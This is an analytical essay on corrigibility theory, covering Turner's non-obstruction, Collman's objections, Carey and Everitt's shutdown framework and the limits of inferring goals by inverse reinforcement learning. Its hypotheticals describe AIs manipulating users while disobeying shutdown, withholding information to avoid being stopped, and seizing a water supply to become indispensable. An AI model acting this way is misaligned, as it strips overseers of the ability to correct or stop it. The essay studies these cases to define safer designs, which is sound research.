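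These are strong results about new situations, but the altered tasks barely change the goal, since people want treasure just as much when the story is about magic carpets as when it is about spaceships.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) comes closest to testing a changed goal. For four tasks, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J and left the rest of the transcript unchanged. If Centaur had followed the order, it would have become bad at predicting the original participants, who never received it. It got somewhat worse, but still predicted them better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. I would put less weight on this test, because the transcript still included the participant's earlier choices, and a reader who saw someone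 repeatedly choose other letters would reasonably infer that they were ignoring the order. A better test would give the new instruction to real people and see whether Centaur predicts their choices.

Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as people's tendency to repeat themselves. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it could outperform specialised models even with no task in the prompt. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this more widely, using eight smaller models trained in the same way and 27 experiments. When they removed the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When they also blanked out what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models fell below chance.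 So these models don't rely on choice history alone, but the instructions, which usually state the goal, matter least to their accuracy. Perhaps the feedback reveals the goal, since a line like "you get 50 points" strongly suggests that the participant is trying to earn points.

A model of pol also has to produce a whole course of behaviour without relying on a real person's earlier choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) let Centaur play by itself. In one task, the first of two options paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. People notice the swap after several rounds and switch options. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it stuck with the first option throughout, even though it had predicted people's next choices well in this task.

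The evidence conflicts on whether Centaur explores as people do in another gambling task, where people explore more when they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's choices did not vary with the number of rounds the way people's do. Different policies can earn similar totals, but that doesn't explain why the two findings about exploration disagree.

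Even a perfect version of Centaur might describe people in general but miss the difference between Maya and Tom. Oh and Gobet note that neither Psych-101 nor its successor follows the same individual across experiments, so the data cannot show how one person's behaviour changes between goals. Binz and colleagues (2026) gave language models details such as a participant's age, education and clinical diagnosis, but these details made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that individual.

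More fundamentally, *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't explain it. This objection matters less for pol than for psychology, since pol only has to return the right behaviour. The critics' complaint that Centaur lacks basic human limits is more serious for pol, because a model without those limits would overestimate what people can attain. Critics quoted in *Science* (2025) mention that Centaur can recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman speed.

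### Goals that no experiment can hand over

All of this evidence concerns modest goals that people pursue for a short time, such as earning points for an hour in a laboratory. Someone who pursued a goal for thirty years would learn new skills, recruit friends, get discouraged and perhaps change their mind about how to pursue it, and short experiments give little idea of how that would turn out. Even Turner's suggested horizon of about a year is far longer than most experiments.

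Alien goals are even harder to test. An experimenter could pay Maya a dollar for every paperclip she made, but she would be making them because she wanted the money. She would still refuse to steal wire and would stop in time for dinner. To find her pol for wanting nothing except paperclips, the experimenter would have to offer a payment that outweighed her conscience, her friends and her own safety, which no experimenter can do and no ethics board would allow.

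Some goals would also change the abilities that pol is meant to capture. Maya's patience and attention depend partly on what she cares about. If she wanted only paperclips, she might become extraordinarily focused, or so indifferent to everything else that she stopped sleeping properly. Philosophers have met this problem in other theories that define something by what would happen under different conditions. Making the condition true can change the thing the definition was supposed to describe. Robert Shope named this problem the conditional fallacy in 1978.

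We could change Maya's goal and hold everything else about her fixed, but this gives a definite answer only if her abilities can be separated from her motives. We could instead let her character change along with the goal, but then we need to know how it would change. The choice can decide whether an AI is obstructive. In the pancake game, switching the AI on set back a careful person pursuing P3 but not a careless one, so whether the AI obstructs someone depends on whether wanting P3 would make them pay attention.

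Restricting S to goals close to ones people already have, such as a longer working day or a different breakfast, would limit the problem, because "what would you do?" usually has a fairly clear answer for those goals. But non-obstruction would then guarantee nothing about more distant goals that a person might later have.

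## What if the person pursues the goal badly?

Whether an AI is non-obstructive depends partly on how well the person pursues their goal. Joe Collman, an alignment researcher whom Turner had thanked for comments on the proposal, thought this caused trouble no matter how we treat human error. If we assume that people pursue every goal well, an AI can pass the test and still be ruinous for anyone less capable. But if pol includes people's real mistakes, an AI may have to protect the results of those mistakes to pass.

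### Assuming that people play well

In the pancake game, someone pursuing P1 gets 10 from pancakes, 4 from donuts and nothing from dogs. Suppose that with an AI off, the person chooses between donuts and dogs, and easily gets the 4. With the AI on, pancakes are also available, but the person has to type a long code to get their choice, and any typing error releases the dogs. Someone who never mistypes then gets 10, while someone who mistypes nine times out of ten gets an average of 1. Designers who assume flawless typing will call the AI non-obstructive, even though it leaves the second person 3 points worse off on average.

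The loss could be far larger, because a calculation that assumes people make no mistakes doesn't limit the harm a mistake could do. Collman imagined an AI that leaves people on a "knife-edge between chasms" and blames them for falling. He added that people who never made catastrophic errors wouldn't have an alignment problem.

Turner's definition uses the person's real policy, mistakes included, so the typing errors belong in pol, and the AI counts as obstructive for anyone who makes them often enough. But including real mistakes in pol also lowers the standard that the AI has to meet, and lowers it unevenly.

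### Allowing for real mistakes

Suppose Maya knows that she wants more time at the office but hasn't worked out why. She may want to get more done (goal P) or she may like the company (goal Q). Either way, her plan for now is to arrive early and sit at the big shared table, which has a payoff of 100 for Q but only 40 for P. An AI could suggest that she spend the first hour in a quiet room, which would have a payoff of 99 for Q and 90 for P.

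Maya can't tell P from Q, so she would follow the advice whichever is her goal. If her goal is Q, she ends up with 99 when she could have had 100. The AI is therefore obstructive with respect to Q, while an AI that doesn't share the idea is not. Collman's version is more abstract but has the same structure, with advice that works 99% as well for Q and much better for P.

Collman's general complaint was that non-obstruction forbids trading a small loss on one goal for large gains on many others. Suppose one AI changes the attainable utilities of a long list of goals by (+1, 0, ..., 0), and another changes them by (−1, +10, ..., +10). Non-obstruction accepts the first, which does almost nothing, and rejects the second, which helps nearly every goal a great deal. In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. Non-obstruction applies the same no-harm requirement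 to goals instead of people, and Collman thought this was likely to cause problems under almost any baseline.

In his more dramatic example, people left to themselves might hastily build some other powerful system that turns the world into a utopia for fans of 1980s hairstyles. They would make this mistake under many of the goals they might have, so with the AI off, attainable utility is high for the hairstyle goal and low for the others, say 100 for hairstyles and 30 for each of two other goals. An AI that persuades people to stop and think might change these figures to 90, 95 and 95. This AI is obstructive, because anyone who wanted the hairstyles loses 10 by waiting. An AI is not obstructive if it lets the mistake happen and makes the result slightly better for people with the other goals, giving 100, 40 and 40.

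Collman argued that the problem gets worse if the condition must also hold at every later point, as Turner would ideally want. Once people notice their mistake, they may be better off without an AI that is still committed to the hairstyle world. An AI can avoid reaching that point by making the hairstyle world irreversible while people are still heading for it.

None of this happens if the hairstyle goal is outside S, because the AI has no obligations toward goals outside S. But S has to be wide because people don't know exactly what they want, and a wider S is more likely to include a goal that some blunder accidentally advances.

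### Turner's reply

Turner agreed that non-obstruction preserves whatever does best by default, and that we should hope for more from an AI. One option is for the AI to make people more capable in general, for example by giving someone a lot of money and then shutting itself off. That would help them whether they were pursuing P or its opposite. Collman replied that even this depends on pol. If someone pursuing the opposite of P uses software with a bug that drops the minus sign, the money helps them do the wrong thing faster. Turner hadn't claimed that money helps every possible pol, and didn't see why such cases mattered for real people, who are reasonably good at pursuing the relevant goals.

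Turner and Collman also disagreed about how much people's success would vary from goal to goal without the AI. Turner expected people to find reasonable ways to pursue most goals. Collman expected them to become very powerful and then aim at the wrong thing, which would serve a few goals extremely well and neglect the rest.

Turner's main reply was that non-obstruction is a conceptual frame for explaining why we want corrigibility, and that nobody should use it as a rule for selecting AIs. Turner added that if pol is hopeless, a corrigible AI won't lead to good outcomes either, presumably because people would correct it badly.

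This is a good answer to the worry that an AI built to satisfy the condition would hide bad news from people, since Turner never proposed building one, but it is less convincing in Maya's case. Most people would count the advice as an improvement, and so should any frame meant to explain what we want from an AI. We can describe the advice accurately in Turner's vocabulary, as impact aligned with P and very slightly obstructive with respect to Q. It is a mistake, though, to treat "no loss for any goal" as the minimum that every acceptable AI must meet.

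### What counts as "off"?

Much of the dispute is about what would happen without the AI. Turner suggested a stronger objection than Collman's, in which people who never switch on the first AI switch on a second one that destroys the world whatever their goals are. Almost anything passes when compared with that outcome. Another commenter pointed out a regress. If people respond to a failed start by rebooting, "off" means running a nearly identical AI, so the two sides of the comparison hardly differ. Turner considered both readings of "off" unreasonable. It was supposed to mean what the designers could achieve using their own power over a limited time, such as a month.

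Turner also gave an example in which the literal baseline misleads. People switch on many AIs that maximise clicks on advertisements, one after another, and each makes it a little harder to do anything except click. Suppose attainable utility for most goals falls from 10 to 2. Someone then switches on a weak but well-meaning AI, which raises it to 2.1. The new AI is non-obstructive compared with the situation just before it was switched on, yet people have already lost most of their control over the future. Turner concluded that we should compare AIs with an earlier state of affairs, such as the early 21st century.

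That would fix one problem, but measured against the original 10, the well-meaning AI looks obstructive at 2.1, although it has harmed nobody. A designer deciding whether to switch on a particular AI needs to know what that AI would change. The older baseline is more useful for judging a series of AIs, none of which does much damage alone.

Collman doubted that anyone could define a baseline that contains no powerful optimiser, since people who kept improving and connecting themselves might become one. He also described an AI, X, that only has to beat a modest past standard and so lets somebody build a narrow-minded AI, Y, which then makes its results irreversible. If the condition now applies afresh, X must either preserve what Y has locked in or shut down, even if X had the power to counter it. Collman thought that anyone who wants AIs to beat some modest level for every goal should just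 say so, without inventing a special meaning for "off".

His own first fix was to compare the AI with what people would achieve if they knew everything the AI knows. An AI would then gain nothing by hiding a mistake, because informed people wouldn't make it. He later dropped this comparison because it assumes people have knowledge they lack. An AI could take actions that only people with that knowledge would survive, just as the AI with the typing code is safe only for people who never mistype.

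### A 2% allowance

Turner and Collman agreed the problem was real, and Turner suggested allowing a small margin. Collman's written version requires that, for every goal considered, switching the AI on leaves a person with at least 98% of what they could attain without it. Maya's adviser now passes, because Q keeps 99%. The next table applies both rules to the hairstyle case, where the attainable utilities with the AI off are 100, 30 and 30.

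| What the AI does | Hairstyles | Goal A | Goal B | No loss allowed | 2% loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the blunder happen and softens it | 100 | 40 | 40 | passes | passes |
| Persuades people to pause briefly | 99 | 90 | 90 | fails | passes |
| Persuades people to think for a long time | 90 | 95 | 95 | fails | fails |
| Takes 2% from every goal | 98 | 29.4 | 29.4 | fails | passes |

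So the margin helps when correcting a mistake reduces the payoff only slightly. Collman expected this to be the usual case, with even a few thousand years of reflection reducing the payoff by less than 2%. This is plausible for goals that depend on a future lasting millions of years, but Turner's comparison covers a year or a month. If the payoff builds up evenly over a year, a 2% margin leaves room for about a week of thinking.

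As the last row shows, the margin lets through an AI that helps nobody. If 35 such AIs arrive in turn, and each gets a fresh allowance, people end up with less than half of what they started with (0.98³⁵ is about 0.49), a loss that Turner's fixed baseline would detect.

A percentage loss also depends on where we set zero. Subtracting 98 from every payoff for Q leaves the goal unchanged, but Maya's payoff then falls from 2 to 1, a loss of 50%.

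In the trade that bothered Collman, the loss of 1 falls within the margin if the goal started at 50 or more. A loss of 3 from a starting point of 100 still rules an AI out, however much the AI helps with the other goals. Collman considered adding up attainable utility across goals instead, which would permit such trades, but later decided that this looked nothing like corrigibility.

### Asking only that people know when to stop

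Carey and Everitt require much less of the person, who only has to be good at stopping the AI when it does harm, not at pursuing goals. In their model, the AI acts, the human may ask it to shut down, the AI acts again, and then it either shuts down or keeps going.

Write H = 0 for a request to shut down, S = 0 for the shutdown itself, and U for the human's utility. Obedience and vigilance then have precise definitions, and a third property, caution, joins them:

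- An AI is obedient if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that we set the request by hand, so the AI must be certain to shut down even on occasions when this human would never have asked. Any further AIs it has created must shut down too.
- An AI ensures vigilance if, under its policy, the probability is 1 that the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing looks worse.
- An AI is cautious if the expected value of U with S = 0 is at least 0, so that shutting it down does no harm on average.

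Vigilance allows needless shutdown requests, so somebody who immediately shuts down every AI is perfectly vigilant. Vigilance is therefore a much weaker requirement than having a competent policy.

When all three properties hold, the human's average utility can't fall below 0. Whenever continuing looks worse than shutdown, the human gets the shutdown utility. Otherwise, letting the AI run is at least as good as shutdown. The overall average is therefore no lower than the average under shutdown, which caution guarantees is at least 0. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) makes the AI responsible for obedience and caution, and the overseer responsible for vigilance.

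### Two chatbots with the same score

The chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks shows why obedience matters even when results are good. In Carey and Everitt's version, the user is equally likely to enjoy or dislike the conversation. The user gets 1 if a conversation they enjoy continues, −1 if one they dislike continues, and 0 if the chatbot shuts down. Users normally ask the chatbot to stop exactly when they dislike the conversation. Manipulation reverses this, so they ask it to stop exactly when they enjoy the conversation.

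We can work out the average payoff for each of the four combinations. The last column is for a user whose values have changed so that they only want the chatbot to do as they ask. Their payoff is 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't.

| Chatbot | Enjoys it | Dislikes it | Average | Average if the user only wants obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, obeys | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Honest, does the opposite | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | −1 |
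| Manipulates, obeys | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | 1 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

Under the original values, the honest, obedient chatbot and the manipulative, disobedient one both earn 1/2, because the manipulation and the disobedience cancel out, so both chatbots keep talking to users who like it and stop for those who don't. If the user instead wants only obedience, always shutting down would earn 0, since half of the users would have asked for that and half wouldn't, and only the honest chatbot would earn more.

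The chatbot that manipulates and then obeys does perfectly well on the obedience goal but fails on the original goal, where its payoff is −1/2. If the set of goals contained only obedience, we would not detect this failure.

Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse, whether or not anyone asks. The manipulative, disobedient chatbot meets this definition. Under certain conditions, so do AIs that infer a person's values and then try to serve them, an approach called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In some simple problems, these AIs follow instructions from a person who gives optimal ones but may ignore a less rational person. That could help someone who asks for the wrong things by mistake, but it also gives people who pursue their goals badly less control over the AI, and they lose out if the AI is wrong about their values.

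### What the theorem proves

Carey and Everitt's theorem equates being non-obstructive with being obedient and ensuring vigilance, but only for changes of goal and behaviour that preserve vigilance, meaning that the human is still vigilant in every case where they were before.

The argument that obedience and vigilance imply non-obstruction is the one above without the step about caution. We only need to check that both properties still hold after a change of goal. Vigilance holds by assumption. Obedience holds because its definition sets the request directly, overriding any new habits the human has, and because the human's utility comes too late in the sequence to affect whether the AI shuts down.

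For the other direction, the proof changes the goal to make any fault as harmful as necessary. Suppose an AI is worth 10 on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day it does something worth −5, which a tired user fails to stop. On average it is worth 9.85, well above a shutdown value of 0. Now suppose the user's values change so that the bad day is worth −10,000, but their behaviour stays the same. The average falls to 9.9 − 100 = −90.1. The user is vigilant on exactly the same days as before, because the penalty applies only where continuing was already worse than shutting down. So the theorem covers this change, and the AI is obstructive.

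If the fault is disobedience, there is a situation in which the AI might ignore a request. The proof changes the human's behaviour so that they make a request in that situation, and adds a large penalty for ignoring it. This change also qualifies, because an extra request never makes anyone less vigilant.

A 2% allowance for lapses, or any other fixed percentage, wouldn't help the AI, because even one lapse in a million uses is too many if some goal makes that lapse harmful enough. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance with probability 1 is a strict requirement and expect some existing methods to fail to meet it.

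### People who stop paying attention

Some changes could make people less vigilant. Suppose a user enjoys talking to the honest, obedient chatbot, then gradually stops enjoying it but keeps chatting out of habit and never asks it to stop. Their payoff is now −1, whereas shutting the chatbot down would give them 0. If we put the habit into pol, the chatbot is obstructive for this user by both Turner's definition and Carey and Everitt's, so the theorem holds only because it excludes this user.

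Their past vigilance is also weak evidence that they will be vigilant later. While they enjoyed the conversation, there was nothing to stop, so they counted as vigilant without watching the chatbot at all. The theorem therefore does restrict pol. People may be clumsy in every other way, but whatever they come to want, they must notice when the AI is making them worse off. This is much easier than pursuing every goal well, but Collman's worry about people who fall short still applies to anyone who fails to notice.

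People can also only judge by what they know. Suppose an AI is worth 1 on nine days out of ten and −5 on the tenth, and it hides which days are bad. The average is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so a vigilant person lets it run. If they could recognise the bad days, they would shut it down on those days and average 0.9. Carey and Everitt say that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. Their definitions seem to support only the weaker claim that withholding information can't leave people worse off on average than shutting the AI down.

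How the framework treats Maya's adviser depends on how we model her uncertainty. If P and Q are separate goals on the list, the advice lowers the payoff for Q by one point, so the adviser is obstructive. But we can instead give Maya a single utility function that depends on why she likes the office, which she doesn't know. If the two explanations are equally likely, the advice gives her (99 + 90)/2 = 94.5 on average, compared with (100 + 40)/2 = 70 if she shuts the adviser down before it speaks, so a vigilant Maya can keep it on. This allows the trade that Collman wanted, but it requires putting P and Q on a common scale.

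Another approach defines corrigibility without reference to how the person behaves. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to its goal. Its method rewards each action according to how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected updates, so the AI loses no reward by accepting one. In simple navigation puzzles and in tests with language models writing code, systems with such goals accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update came. This makes correction possible for people who attempt it, but it doesn't help the user who keeps chatting out of habit.

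### An AI that nobody can afford to shut down

The theorem doesn't require caution, so it allows an AI that makes itself indispensable. Suppose an AI takes over a city's water supply in a way that leaves nobody else able to run it. Shutting the AI down would now be worth −50. It then runs the supply partly for its own purposes, which leaves people at −10. A vigilant person doesn't ask for shutdown, because −10 is better than −50, but the AI would obey if they did. It is non-obstructive by Carey and Everitt's definition, although people would have had 0 if they had never switched it on.

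Turner's comparison with never switching the AI on would catch this, and so would requiring caution, since −50 is below 0. But whether an AI counts as cautious depends on the person's goal. An AI might restore the water supply before shutting down but leave the river permanently altered, which matters only for some goals. To protect every goal in S, the AI would have to be cautious for each one, with 0 set to the payoff the person would have had without the AI.

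Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises some task reward on condition that the AI is obedient, cautious and ensures vigilance. Applying it directly requires the human's true utility function, because the definitions of vigilance and caution both contain it. Designers who had that function could build an AI to maximise it, and would have much less use for instructions. In practice, designers would have to approximate vigilance and caution. For vigilance, Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, training the AI to explain the consequences of its plans, and using tools that inspect its internal workings for lies. For caution, they suggest methods that favour small or reversible effects, including one that Turner helped develop. These methods don't require precise knowledge of what the person wants.

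## Can a person's goal be worked out from their behaviour?

Turner's model starts with a goal and returns behaviour. Someone building a machine to serve a particular person usually has the opposite problem, because they can watch the person's behaviour but have to work out the goal from it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced this problem in 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning. A system that knows the goal could do better than the person and act sensibly in situations the person never faced. We can't count on either from a system that only imitates the person.

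Economists have worked on nearly the same problem for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares their work with inverse reinforcement learning. In one example, Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past sales can't show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish drivers want from a car, then calculated what people with those wants would do if the tax fell.

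We can work out a person's goal from their behaviour only if we already know how wants lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing that. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The pair fits a person with policy π if p(R) = π.

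A planner is the same kind of function as pol. Turner treats pol as given and varies the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows only the policy, which in Turner's terms is one output of pol, and has to guess both the function and the goal that produced it.

### Three explanations of a smoker

Nina buys a packet of cigarettes at the same kiosk every morning. At least three pairs fit this behaviour.

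| Planner | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best action | Buying is worth 1, walking past 0 | Buys |
| Always picks the worst action | Buying is worth −1, walking past 0 | Buys |
| Buys whatever the goal is | Anything | Buys |

A helpful machine would fetch Nina's cigarettes if the top row is right and hide them if the middle row is right. The bottom row gives it no guidance.

Asking Nina doesn't settle the matter. If she tells her friends that she would love to quit, saying so is also something she does, so it is part of her policy, and the top row can include a payoff for it. The same method works for any policy, even a thermostat's. If a reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else, a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward will reproduce the policy exactly.

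Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 makes the point general:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

The first part is true because there is a planner that returns π whatever the goal. The second part only restates what it means for p to be able to produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it applies even to an observer who already knows the person's entire policy, including what they would do in situations that never come up, so watching them for longer can't help.

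Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities. Doubling every payoff doesn't change which actions are best, and some other ambiguities disappear once the observer has seen a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. Seeing Nina in more environments wouldn't resolve her case, because a perfectly irrational Nina who hates cigarettes would always behave the same way as a perfectly rational Nina who loves them.

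### How badly could an AI do?

Define the regret of a policy under R as the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best available for R. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from work by Tom Everitt and others on faulty reward signals. Whatever policy π an AI follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over R and π′ of Reg(π′, R).

Under some reward function, the AI's policy has a regret at least half as large as the largest possible. Some reward function R has the widest gap, D, between its best and worst policies, and the AI's policy falls somewhere in this gap. Its distance from the top is its regret under R. Its distance from the bottom is its regret under −R, because reversing the payoffs turns the worst policy into the best. The two distances add up to D, so at least one of them must be D/2 or more.

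Suppose an AI decides whether Nina gets cigarettes. The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, so a wrong choice leaves her 2 worse off than the right one. Tossing a coin leaves her 1 worse off on average, whichever choice is right, and no other method has a better worst case.

This bound covers every reward function, including ones nobody would seriously attribute to a smoker. An observer who could rule those out would do much better, and the obvious way to try is to prefer simpler explanations.

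### Preferring simple explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it (its Kolmogorov complexity). They show that the three silly explanations of Nina are about as simple as an explanation can be.

A program that outputs any pair (p, R) that fits her can output her policy with one more instruction, "apply p to R". A program that outputs her policy can output one of the silly pairs with a few more lines, for example by wrapping the policy in a planner that ignores its input. So each silly pair is at most slightly more complex than any pair that fits, including the true one. The proof assumes a programming language in which these extra instructions are short. Some such assumption is necessary, because one could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true pair.

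They also prove a result that holds whatever the sensible explanation turns out to be. Suppose it is that Nina wants to quit smoking but gives in to cravings. We can reverse her goal, so that she wants to keep smoking, and replace her planner with one that does for each goal what the old planner did for its opposite. The two reversals cancel, so the new pair produces the same behaviour. It is also about as simple, since it adds little more than two minus signs. Simplicity is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has one set of values or the opposite.

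Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture, on informal evidence, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the silly ones. A preference for simplicity would then lead the observer to a silly answer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how much of each offer was bias, and people disagree about such judgements. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice in Allais's gambles was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Each of these judgements adds information that is not in the policy.

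The conjecture is plausible, but it could fail if the human brain contains something like a goal and a separate planner. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might then use both, and the sensible pair would be nearly as simple as the silly ones. The observer would still have no way to choose between the sensible pair and its reverse, because the two would be equally simple.

Changing how we measure simplicity doesn't help much either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves silly pairs near the minimum. Limiting only the goal's complexity allows the pair in which the goal is zero everywhere, and limiting only the planner's allows the pair in which the planner takes the highest immediate reward. Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs in Nina's table, but other silly pairs can divide the complexity between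 the two in any proportion.

### Normative assumptions

Yet people judge each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn by watching behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, which concern which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and propose building some into any system that infers goals.

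Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give some examples in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and this is bad; a person's moral values matter more than their tastes; and a person would want their unconscious prejudices removed.

People's agreement is good evidence that they share assumptions like these. It is weaker evidence that the assumptions don't come from observation, because each of us can also observe our own mind. But to apply what I learn about myself to Nina, I have to assume that she resembles me, and her behaviour can't prove that.

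The agreement also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Even one person's account of their own values can change with the order of survey questions.

Experts disagree too, even when they use the same formula. Suppose Nina skips her cigarettes one morning in ten. Researchers in machine learning often model her with a Boltzmann policy and treat the skipped mornings as mistakes. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists derive the same formula by assuming that she always chooses what is best for her, but that her payoffs vary from day to day in ways the observer can't see, perhaps because she sometimes has a sore throat. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, but a helpful machine would remind her to buy cigarettes only under the first.

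Paying people doesn't avoid the need for an assumption either. Suppose Nina walks past the kiosk when someone offers her $50 to do so. This doesn't refute the idea that her behaviour ignores her goals, because "walk past if offered $50" was already part of her policy, and a planner that returns this policy for every goal still fits. To learn anything about her goals from the payment, we have to assume that she prefers more money to less, as Vernon Smith's method does. This assumption is very safe for most people, but it is still normative.

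Strong assumptions can work well when people's goals are fairly uncontroversial. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, a model with 360 million parameters that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Most drivers want a quick, safe and pleasant journey and are reasonably good at getting one, so assuming that they choose sensible routes does little harm.

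Assuming that people like the videos they finish could harm them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends a video each day to each of 150 users, choosing from 1,000 options. A user's chance of finishing a video depended equally on their tastes and on their weakness for tricks such as cliffhangers. When the system knew both and aimed for videos that users would finish, they finished about 77% of its choices but were worse off than if they had done something else (about −2.4, where 0 means equally well off). When it chose by taste alone, users finished only about 46% but were better off, at about +3. Someone who took finishing a video as evidence of liking it would have preferred the version that left users worse off. Gorman and Armstrong built this gap between finishing and benefiting into the simulation, so it shows how a wrong assumption can hurt people, but not how often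 this happens.

Nobody has a complete list of the right assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong think writing one by hand would be prohibitively complex, partly because people are often unaware of the assumptions they make. They expect programmers to try some assumptions, see what the AI does and revise them. They warn that the AI's goals will be wrong until this process is finished.

### Small errors in the assumed planner

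Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes a planner, usually an optimal one, a Boltzmann policy or something similar. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that these models are well known to be wrong in most applications. This may not matter much if a slightly wrong planner leads to an inferred goal that is only slightly wrong.

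Some ambiguity remains even if the planner is right. Imagine a club that pays Nina 90 when she enters and charges her 100 when she leaves the next day. If she values tomorrow's payoffs at 0.9 times today's, the charge is worth −90 to her when she enters, so the two cancel out. The club's terms then don't affect her behaviour, and an observer can't tell whether her payoff function includes them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, in general, a noisily rational agent's behaviour reveals its reward function only up to terms of this kind, called potentials. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this rule to a much wider class of environments, and adds that behaviour can't reveal payoffs for situations that never arise.

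Potentials are harmless as long as the observer is right about how the person discounts the future. If Nina's discount factor were 0.901 instead of 0.9, entering the club would lower her total payoff by 0.1. If the sums were a million times larger, it would lower her payoff by 100,000, but at 0.9 she still wouldn't care. An observer who thinks her factor is 0.901 will therefore see that she ignores the club and conclude that little is at stake for her there, missing terms that at 0.901 would outweigh everything else in her payoff function.

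Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Their *behavioural model* is a function from reward functions to policies, the same kind of object as pol. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1. At 0.5, the two are almost unrelated. For a very wide class of behavioural models, if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred goal and the true one is less than 0.5.

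The same is true of errors about how the world responds to a person's actions. Tom takes the bridge every day because of his false belief about the ferry. An observer who assumes Tom knows the ferry's record will conclude that he doesn't care about long hours at the office. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's whole model of the world as only partly revealed by behaviour, and examines which actions are still possible given that uncertainty.

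Tiny errors about the policy itself can also matter. Under a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, someone who values tea at 0.001 and coffee at 0 chooses tea 50.025% of the time. With the values swapped, they choose tea 49.975% of the time. An observer would need millions of choices to tell these opposite goals apart reliably. Errors in β are harmless, because they only rescale the inferred goal.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a nearly correct model can lead to a badly wrong goal, but their proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the observer happened to record, which is unlikely to occur by chance. They then prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity,

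expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person.

Here c measures how clearly the behaviour distinguishes one goal from nearby ones, and the model's error is the average divergence between its predictions and the person's actual policy. Under this condition, a more accurate model gives a better guarantee.

Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then inferred the pad's position from their play using a series of models ranging from a near-perfect player to this imitation. The more closely the model resembled the real players, the more accurate the inferred position was.

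These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one goal fits the data best, and in the game the unknown goal was a single number, the position of the pad. Such a narrow set of candidates excludes the club's strange terms and the goal of crashing. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, but acknowledge that a smaller set might avoid some of their worst cases if it still contains the true goal. That is hard to ensure outside a game, where people's possible goals vary much more.

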